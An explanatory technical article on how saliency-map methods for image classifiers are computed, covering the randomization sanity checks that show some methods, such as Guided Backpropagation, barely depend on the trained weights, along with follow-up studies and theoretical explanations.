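# Limits of saliency maps and proxy-task evaluations as explanations of neural network decisions

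## What is a saliency map, and what would make it an explanation?

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's output. It is drawn from an array with the same height and width as the image and one number for each pixel. A high number is meant to indicate that the pixel was important. Software usually displays the array as a heatmap beside or on top of the original image. Researchers also call these maps sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps, and they call the score of a single input feature its attribution. The map alone does not establish whether the highlighted pixels drove the output, which is hard to determine.

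The networks discussed here are mostly image classifiers. A classifier is a function $S: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$ that takes an image as a list of $d$ numbers (for a color photograph, a red, a green and a blue value per pixel) and returns $C$ raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The network computes the logits through many layers of weighted sums, most of them followed by a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) learned from 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. Training sets the weights, but nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from them.

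People use saliency maps for different reasons. A developer may want to debug a model that mislabels certain photographs. An auditor may be looking for shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right label in the data but have nothing to do with the object itself. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a well-known case from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Others have to decide whether to accept a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a doctor who would see which part of a scan led to a recommendation and could then compensate for the model's weaknesses. All of these uses require a map that depends on what the network computes. The doctor also needs the map to lead to better decisions than the doctor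 would make without it.

### How the common methods compute a map

Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for each input value, how fast the logit would rise or fall if that value changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that approximation. They took absolute values and, for color images, kept the largest of the three channels. The whole map costs one backward pass through the network.

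Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, multiplies each gradient entry by the input value at the same position (written $\odot$). In a linear model, the result is exactly what each feature adds to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, this method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognizes the ball.

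Both methods break down where the function goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input:

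$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

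SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. It adds random noise to the image, computes a map $E$ by any of the methods above, repeats this $N$ times and takes the average:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change in the pictures beyond 50 samples.

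Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, alters the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient calculation works back from the logit layer by layer, and at each ReLU it blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1},$$

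where $f^l$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps come out sharp, but as Wang and colleagues note, the method cannot identify features that count against the class.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern turns up. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ cells of each grid to obtain a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

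$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The Grad-CAM map looks like a soft blob when enlarged to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map entry by entry with the Guided Backpropagation map, $E_{\text{GradCAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$.

Three other methods come up often. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that a common variant of LRP reduces to gradient times input when every nonlinearity is a ReLU. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, switches parts of the input on and off, records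 the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each feature with its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added.

A saliency map's appearance also depends on how the computed values are displayed. A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the values at about the 99th percentile.

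### One function, two rankings

A simple function shows why these methods need not agree. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the point $x = (1, 4)$, where the output is $3 - 8 = -5$. The gradient is $(3, -2)$, so $x_1$ matters more by absolute value. Gradient times input is $(3, -8)$, so $x_2$ matters more. Both calculations are correct. The rankings differ because the gradient measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in each feature, while gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes to the current output, compared with a value of zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives $(3, -8)$, as does the crude method of setting one feature at a time to zero and subtracting the new output from the original.

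Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose that capital in ten years is $1.05$ times one investment plus $10$ times another. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient, which is almost ten times as large for the second investment. But if the investor put 50,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 52,500 of the final 62,500 dollars come from the first. The word "important" can mean either kind of attribution, so viewers have to guess which one a heatmap shows unless it is labeled.

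Completeness does not narrow down the scores much either. In the example, any two scores that add up to $-5$ satisfy it, including $(0, -5)$ and $(100, -105)$. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, there are as many unknown scores as input features but only one prediction to constrain them, so choosing among the possible scores requires a further assumption. A disagreement between two maps is therefore not in itself evidence that either one misrepresents the network. To show that a map does, a critic needs a claim about the network that the map gets wrong.

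### Faithfulness and plausibility

The more an explanation reflects what the model computes, the more faithful it is; the more it looks right to a person, the more plausible it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and complained that many researchers conflate the two or never say which one they are evaluating.

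An edge detector's output can look like a highly plausible explanation without being at all faithful to the network. The detector is a classic image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. Given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and a viewer who knows that a network labeled the photo "bird" may well take the outline for the reason. But the detector uses no information from the network, so it would draw the same outline if the network had answered "truck". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared such outlines with real saliency maps and found some of them strikingly similar.

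A map can also be faithful but implausible. If a classifier recognizes wolves by snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, which looks wrong but reveals the fault an auditor is looking for. A method tuned to highlight the animal would hide that fault. This is a problem for judging maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they checked, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which is a test of plausibility. They acknowledged that the noise they were smoothing away might accurately reflect how the network works. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied SmoothGrad to a newer kind of map and stated that it was still uncertain whether the noise reflects the model or only the limitations of the method.

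Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would keep human judgment out of faithfulness tests, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. That seems right for the networks people use in practice, but it doesn't rule out experiments in which a researcher builds the model and knows in advance what it relies on.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness. They found that researchers measure it by relying on three assumptions, often without stating them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too. The third, used in tests that delete the highlighted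 parts of an input, is that the parts contribute independently of each other. None of the three can be taken for granted. For example, two networks can reach identical answers by different internal processes, and it is debatable whether an explanation should reflect the process or only the answers.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input, and finding one more counterexample teaches little. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a method for a single failure, but it doesn't justify using an edge detector as an explanation, because its output is unrelated to the model on every input.

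### Three levels of evaluation

Faithfulness is only one property an evaluation can test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Name used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task | Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help | Decision task |
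| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, do a simplified task | Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output | Proxy task |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part; a formula stands in for quality | A program counts how few features an explanation uses | Automatic score |

Results from the more demanding levels of evaluation are supposed to justify the simpler ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought an automatic score was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation that scores well. They listed as an open problem which simplified tasks preserve the essence of the real one.

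The literature uses the word "proxy" in two senses. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for the level of evaluation without people, where a formula is the proxy. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, use it for simplified tasks that people perform. In their proxy task, participants predicted whether an AI would judge a plate of food to exceed a given percentage of fat. In what they call the actual task, participants made that judgment themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation. From here on, "proxy task" has this second sense, and "automatic scores" are measures computed without participants.

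Good results on a decision task would answer the doctor's question, but they would not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But none of the heatmaps would show what the classifier relied on. A faithful map may also be too hard to read to help anyone, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence.

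### Measuring how alike two maps are

Many automatic tests compare two maps of the same image, for example from before and after someone has tampered with the network. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. It is 1 for the same order, $-1$ for the reverse order and near 0 for unrelated orders. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps, compares average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it, and averages the results. Identical images score 1. As a check on the scale, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure random noise, and both measures averaged within 0.001 of zero.

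Rank correlation can be computed on signed values or on absolute values, and the choice can reverse a result. In the worked example, the gradient was $(3, -2)$ and gradient times input was $(3, -8)$. Both rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ when the signs are kept, so the rank correlation is 1. Taking absolute values reverses the order for gradient times input but not for the gradient, so the rank correlation becomes $-1$.

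## Do saliency maps change when the network is randomized?

An edge detector cannot explain a network's prediction, because it would draw the same outline for any network. To find out whether a saliency method has the same defect, researchers can change the network drastically and check whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In the model randomization test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the label randomization test, they trained a second network on data with shuffled labels. Some widely used methods produced maps that hardly depended on either the weights or the labels.

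### Why an unchanged map is a problem

Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps as they were. Write $E_S(x)$ for the map that a method produces for network $S$ on image $x$. The method is invariant to a change from $S$ to $S'$ if

$$E_{S'}(x) = E_S(x).$$

Some invariances are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the gradient map, but it doesn't change the predicted class or any of the probabilities either.

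An invariance in a saliency method matters when it conflicts with the task. Suppose a developer wants to know why a network mislabels certain photographs. The fault lies in what the network has learned, which is stored in its weights, so a method that gives the same map whatever the weights are cannot help find it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that anyone who finds such a conflict can safely reject the method for that task. The same reasoning applies to training data. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps do not explain the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

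This argument doesn't require anyone to know what the correct map looks like. It can rule out a method that ignores the weights, since such a method cannot explain what they do, but it cannot show that a method that depends on them is useful. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the resulting noise would pass, because its maps would change completely with every new network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, therefore treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

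### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the model randomization test in two ways. In cascading randomization, they first reset the top layer, which computes the logits, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer that receives the image. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. In independent randomization, they reset one layer at a time and left all the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

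Their largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier trained on the labeled photographs of ImageNet. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring classes for 93.9% of test images. They randomized it in 17 stages, one block per stage, resetting all of the block's weights, biases and normalization variables. They also used two much smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small gray pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected one reached 98.7%. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. A uniform distribution led to the same findings.

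Randomization starts from the top layer, so the first step already destroys the network's ability to classify. Once the logit layer is random, the score for "junco" (a small bird, and the paper's main example) is an arbitrary mixture of the features the lower layers still detect. A developer would hope to see this change reflected in the map.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. When the experimenters randomized one layer at a time, these maps stayed nearly unchanged regardless of the layer.

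In a medical example, the group computed a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray, using an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They then randomized the whole network and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have told from the second one that the network had been randomized.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. The shape of the bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of randomization, because both methods multiply by the image. Rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, as did SSIM and a measure that compares edge directions in the original and randomized maps. But randomization scrambled the signs of the attributions, and the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were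 randomized.

Whether this counts as passing depends on what the user sees. Someone who views positive and negative attributions in different colors may notice the change. But many heatmaps show only the size of each attribution, and in these the randomized network's map looks much like the trained network's. Adebayo and colleagues did not class these two methods as passing or failing. They took the mismatch as evidence that people cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one by looking at the maps alone.

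### Why Guided Grad-CAM fails although Grad-CAM passes

Grad-CAM passes the test, but Guided Grad-CAM fails because it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. If the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changes, most of the detail in the product hardly changes either.

The following made-up example has four pixels. Randomization turns the Grad-CAM map upside down, while the Guided Backpropagation map stays exactly as it was.

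| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, before and after | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, after | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, before | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, after | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps is $-1$, so Grad-CAM passes the test easily, but the correlation between the two products is 0.8. Pixels 1 and 3 swap the top two ranks, but they still stand out, and pixels 2 and 4 still do not. In a real image, the pixels that stand out would mostly lie on edges. Grad-CAM varies slowly across the image, so multiplying by it can brighten or dim a whole region but cannot change the lines inside that region.

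This is a practical problem because people choose Guided Grad-CAM for its detail, which makes the map look precise but doesn't depend on the trained weights.

### Shuffling the labels

A network with random weights is an extreme comparison because it has learned nothing. The label randomization test instead compares two trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labeled "seven", and trained a network until its outputs matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. Large networks can do this by memorizing each image's arbitrary label. On new images, the network did no better than guessing. They then computed saliency maps on the same test images for this network and for one with the same architecture trained on the true labels.

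The paper reports label randomization results only for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, not for photographs, so its evidence on this test is weaker than its evidence on random weights. Digits on a black background are also a special case because most of the pixels are exactly zero. Any method that multiplies by the image gives those pixels an attribution of zero, whatever the network has learned.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The Grad-CAM maps also changed, with their highlighted areas breaking into disconnected pieces. Unlike in the first test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many attributions changed sign, but the digit remained clearly recognizable. The authors thought an analyst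 could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations too.

A saliency map from the network trained on shuffled labels can look convincing even though there is no real pattern for it to explain. The network has memorized that this particular zero is a "seven", but a map that neatly traces the zero doesn't show that.

### The edge detector and confirmation bias

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector on three photographs. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most, and they had also changed least under randomization. The researchers then multiplied an image by the edge detector's output, which turned everything except the edges black, and computed the saliency maps again. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked similar to the originals, which suggests that the edges alone are enough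 to produce most of what these maps show.

The group warned that this resemblance invites confirmation bias. A viewer who already knows that the network answered "junco" will readily accept a bird's outline as the reason for that answer, even if the network's weights are random. Visual inspection is therefore a poor way to distinguish explanations of a model from ordinary image processing.

A saliency map can look like the output of an edge detector and still depend on the network's weights. One example is SEAMS, a method introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) that looks for a set of pixels that is enough to preserve the network's output. Its developers randomized all the weights and recomputed the maps for 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.28 on average, and the regions they selected overlapped by about 4%. SEAMS maps therefore depend heavily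 on the network, though they may still be wrong about which pixels matter.

### What the group claimed

Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that methods that fail the tests cannot support tasks that require faithfulness to the model or to the process that generated the data. Their three examples were finding outliers in the data, explaining the relationship a model has learned between inputs and outputs, and debugging. They acknowledged that a map might ignore the trained weights and still reveal something about the network's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network responds to images in a structured way. Such a map would be suitable only where knowing about the architecture is enough.

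"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" presents its two tests as checks to run before using a method, in the hope of encouraging more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods." It does not claim that the gradient or Grad-CAM is correct because it passed, or that the two tests cover everything worth testing.

In an earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, with no exception for the gradient. They used 200 test images per dataset and measured similarity only by rank correlation. For the gradient, this correlation fell at first and then held up surprisingly well while they randomized the middle of Inception v3. In the later paper, which added signed correlations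 and two further measures, the gradient passed. This favorable result therefore depends partly on how one measures similarity.

In November 2020, the group revised the paper to correct a bug in the Guided Backpropagation experiments, but the conclusions did not change. Other researchers have disputed what the experiments establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that the choice of tasks confounded the results.

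### Object detectors

Most people who later used the tests were checking a new method or a new kind of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied them to object detectors, which name each object in an image and draw a box around it. A saliency map for a detector can explain either the label or the position of one side of the box. They tested three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer EfficientDet-D0, with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each method.

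They randomized each detector in steps, from the last layers backward, and measured SSIM on 15 images. They also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomized detector's map still looked like an edge detector's output or still highlighted only the object in question. Higher scores, up to a maximum of 7, meant that the map depended more on the weights.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
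|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the originals. Overall, the detector made more difference than the saliency method.

The perfect score for Guided Backpropagation is less surprising given that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units. The method differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it handles ReLUs, so the two are identical on this detector. The failure that Adebayo and colleagues found therefore applies to the method on networks with ReLUs, and a developer with a different network would need to repeat the test.

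With Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised SSIM even as the important areas moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret this inconsistently. They write that all the methods pass the model randomization test on all the detectors, but elsewhere they describe Faster R-CNN as failing it and conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. Neither they nor the 2018 paper set a threshold in advance for how much change counts as a pass.

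The label randomization test compared two SSD detectors on a dataset of sonar images of marine debris, one trained on the true data and the other on random labels and boxes with added noise. None of the saliency methods failed the test, but for some kinds of debris the two detectors' maps differed only in intensity and texture. The authors suggest running the tests separately for each class.

### Vision transformers

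Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them through attention layers. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built a restricted version in which patches do not mix their information, so the output is a sum of contributions from individual patches. The saliency map shows those contributions. Randomizing only the final classification layer reduced the correlation with the original map to below 0.5. The correlation then stayed roughly level as they randomized the remaining layers.

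They took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees." The test cannot show this, because noise would also have passed. The network's design is better evidence, since it makes the map part of the calculation. But the design also lowers accuracy. The larger version classified 75.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer of the same type.

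*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports a similar outcome for another method. The researchers randomized the attention layers of DeiT, a small transformer, in four steps from the top down, and the maps degraded. They showed this in pictures but gave no similarity scores, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared two transformers and nine convolutional networks. They found that saliency maps from networks pretrained on another, larger dataset typically depended more on the learned weights, but were not consistently better at highlighting regions marked by experts. Dependence on the weights and agreement with human annotations are separate properties, and improving one need not improve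 the other.

The test also works for networks that assign no class. An embedding network turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduced maps of the features that make two images similar or different to such a network. The developers compared a bee with a fly and randomized the network layer by layer, starting from either end. In both cases, the map lost its structure after the first layer was randomized.

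### How deep to randomize, and how to measure the change

A single pass-or-fail result can hide differences between layers. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a network that recognizes crop diseases, gives results layer by layer. It measthe rank correlation between the original saliency map and the map after each stage of cascading randomization, using 40 pictures of apple leaves.

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
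|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Plus last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Plus late blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Plus middle blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Plus early-middle blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Both methods would have passed if the researchers had compared the trained network only with a fully random one. The intermediate stages of randomization show that SmoothGrad's maps depend on the feature layers but barely on the classifier above them, which turns features into a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and advise caution about its higher scores for finding diseased spots. That caution seems right, because a map can highlight a diseased spot just by following visible texture.

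In a more extreme case, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network, and recomputed the maps from its SplitLRP method. The rank correlation between the new and original maps was about 1.00, so the maps were practically unchanged even though the layers that choose the class were random.

The outcome can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means that they are proportional to each other. By that measure, the method fails badly. But the rank correlation between patches turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high between any two smooth maps with only positive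 values, even if their peaks are in different places. The overlap is more relevant to a user who looks at the brightest patches.

All of these measures compare finished heatmaps, which may hide differences in how they were computed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass of gradient and LRP methods as a distribution over paths through the network. It compares the distributions for trained and randomized networks and finds clear differences even where the heatmaps look alike. In those cases, the calculation depended on the weights, but the dependence was lost when the method added up all the paths that end at the same pixel. This finding doesn't help a user who sees only the heatmap, but it traces the problem to the summing step.

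## How can a saliency map ignore the layers that decide?

The last layers of a classifier turn features such as fur and beaks into a score for each class. If randomizing those layers barely changes the map, their information must get lost on the way back from the logit to the image. One reason is the architecture, since even an untrained convolutional filter can pick out edges. Another is multiplying by the image, which makes the image itself visible in the map. The most damaging is removing negative signals during the backward pass, because the map can then be nearly the same for "cat" and "dog".

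### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network small enough to work through by hand. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a gray image $x$, applies a ReLU (written $\sigma$) at every position and adds up the results, a step called sum pooling:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big((w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

Each pixel affects only the nine filter positions that overlap it. A position adds one of the filter's weights to that pixel's gradient if its ReLU is active, and nothing otherwise. With $a = 1$ for an active ReLU and $a = 0$ for an inactive one, the gradient is

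$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

The image therefore affects the gradient only by determining which of the nine ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, all nine responses are equal, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some ReLUs may be active and others inactive, which gives a different sum.

A single row of pixels is enough to illustrate this. Its brightness jumps from 1 to 5 in the middle and stays constant beyond both ends. At each pixel, an arbitrary filter adds 0.5 times the pixel on the right, −0.9 times the pixel itself and 0.6 times the pixel on the left.

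| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ReLU active? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The gradient is 0.2 in both flat areas, even though one is five times as bright as the other. It differs only at the three pixels around the edge. If all three of the filter's weights were positive, every ReLU would be active and the gradient map would be flat even at the edge.

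Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that a similar principle might apply to networks with many layers. I doubt that it extends to the plain gradient, because sum pooling gives all the responses the same positive weight, whereas the upper layers of a real network give some responses positive weights and others negative ones. With many filters, these contributions can cancel out and leave noise, so the image remains visible only if something prevents the cancellation.

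### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input keeps the image visible because it multiplies the gradient by the image itself. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as digits on a black background.

The following made-up example uses four pixels and two random "gradients".

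| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| First random gradient | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| First product | 0 | −0.06 | 0.45 | −0.70 |
| Second random gradient | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second product | 0 | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

By absolute value, both products rank the pixels in order of brightness, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the correlation is −0.2. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern in the model randomization test.

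Integrated Gradients behaves in the same way, since it multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient equals $w$ everywhere along the line from the baseline to the image. Its average is therefore also $w$, and

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w.$$

Adebayo and colleagues print $w/2$ here because they left an extra $\alpha$ inside the integral. The slip doesn't affect their point, since halving every attribution doesn't change how the map looks. If $w$ is random, the map is a noisy version of the image.

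This doesn't make the attributions wrong, but a viewer who recognizes a digit in the map has learned about the image rather than the network.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Guided Backpropagation never multiplies by the image, yet its maps resemble the image too. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains this using a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the logits. All the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

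Consider a small patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w$ is active on this patch only if $w \cdot y > 0$, which means that it points at least slightly in the direction of $y$. Across many such filters, the parts at right angles to $y$ cancel out, but the parts along $y$ are all positive and add up. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

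The average of the active filters is thus a copy of the patch, even though every filter is random. The ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by its weight $V$ in the final layer. Since $V$ is negative as often as it is positive, the copies cancel out and the map is noise. Guided Backpropagation replaces negative values of $V$ with zero, so the remaining copies all have a positive sign. They add up patch by patch to approximately the original image, whichever class the user asks about.

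The copies are inexact because each patch comes back scaled to the same overall strength, so they match the image closely only if its patches were about equally strong. The averaging also needs enough filters, and larger filters require more of them. For 3 × 3 filters on a color image, the group estimated that bringing the error below 0.1 would take at most about a thousand. Recovery is much harder when every hidden unit is connected to the whole image. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

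A trained network recovers only part of the image. Its first filters mostly respond to edges, and later convolutional layers filter out further patches, including some of the background. This filtering is an advantage over a plain edge detector, but it is almost independent of the class. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to compare maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradient maps differed far more between the two classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

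Guided Backpropagation maps depend on a network's early layers. When Nie and colleagues randomized only the first convolutional layer of a trained VGG-16, the map became blurry, but it hardly changed when they randomized only the fully connected layers above the convolutional ones. Adebayo and colleagues had originally reported that the maps stayed the same even with random early layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traced that result to a bug in the code. The maps are therefore insensitive to fewer layers than first reported, but these still include the layers that choose the class.

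### Why positive-only rules forget the class

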